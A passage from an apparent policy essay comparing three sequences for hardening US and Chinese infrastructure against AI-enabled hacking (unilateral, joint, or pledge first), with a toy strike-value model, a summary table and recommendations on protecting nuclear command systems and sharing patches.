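The three measures can eventually have similar results but differ in how dangerous the transition is. Take the figures from the table above, and suppose each side needs a year of steady work to harden its systems. If both start together, a strike is never worthwhile for the leader, with its value staying at −2.5 or lower all year. If the rival starts a year after the leader, a strike is worthwhile for nearly nine months, from about the eighth month until the middle of the seventeenth. If the rival starts seven months after the leader, a strike never quite becomes worthwhile.

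The exact figures depend on invented inputs, and it is a coincidence that China's AI lag is also about seven months. But the pattern should hold with other inputs. A short delay between the two sides does little harm, because the rival's defences start to improve before the leader's are good enough to matter. A long delay is dangerous, most of all when the leader has finished improving its defences and the rival has barely begun. If systems take years to patch, a rival that starts late could stay exposed for years.

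**Hardening at home first** is the easiest course politically and roughly what the United States is doing. It doesn't require anyone's agreement, and it makes attacking the leading country less rewarding for criminals and governments. But it also makes it safer for that country to launch limited attacks of its own, and it pressures its rival to use its exploits while they still work.

**Hardening both sides together** avoids most of the dangerous middle period, because each side's chance of a successful strike falls as its own exposure to retaliation falls. Until the repairs were finished, both sides would feel some pressure to use their stored exploits before losing them, though neither would be losing them alone. The main obstacle is that the leader has to help, at least by reporting flaws in software that only the rival uses.

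**Pledging first and hardening later** works fastest, because governments can reach an agreement sooner than power companies can replace their control systems. On 20 September 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York (Stanciuc 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*), and the two governments had agreed on an incident channel by the end of that month's summit.

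A pledge could also make the transition safer by raising C, the fixed cost of attacking. At the worst point in the example, the strike was worth only 1.5 to the leader, so losing 2 in alliances and trade for breaking a promise would be enough to change its decision. But a pledge raises C only for the attacks it covers. A promise to leave NC3 alone does not raise C for attacks on ports, the kind of attack that one-sided hardening encourages most.

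A pledge may also be difficult to get. Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) observed before the May summit that it is hard for either country to call for restraint in AI-enabled hacking, and neither has a clean record. After the summit, President Trump seemed to equate Chinese and American conduct in cyberspace, which CSIS thought might add to the uncertainty. His remarks could also be a more honest starting point for a mutual promise, since a government can't easily offer to stop hacking while it denies doing any.

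| Order | What becomes less attractive | What becomes more attractive | How long the added danger lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harden at home first | Attacking the leader's networks | Limited attacks by the leader; early use of the rival's exploits | Until the rival's repairs catch up, from months for ordinary software to years for industrial systems |
| Harden both together | Striking first, for both sides | Early use of exploits, for both sides | While the repairs are under way |
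| Pledge first, harden later | Attacking NC3, and striking out of fear in a crisis | Secret cheating; postponing repairs | Until hardening makes the pledge less necessary |

Pledging first is the best of the three orders, provided that hardening starts at once, before either state knows whether the pledge will hold. Both states should start with nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which they can protect without making it safer for themselves to attack. The leader shouldn't delay fixing the software in its hospitals and power companies for the sake of balance, because criminals would exploit the delay long before any rival felt reassured by it. Instead, it should start sending the rival patches for the rival's own software in the same month that it starts fixing its own.

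The leader can also choose when to remove intruders from its infrastructure. It would do best to start in a quiet period and work through the networks steadily, without announcing a deadline. If it discovers many footholds during a crisis, it should deal first with any that could interfere with missile warning, and tell the other government privately what it is doing and why.
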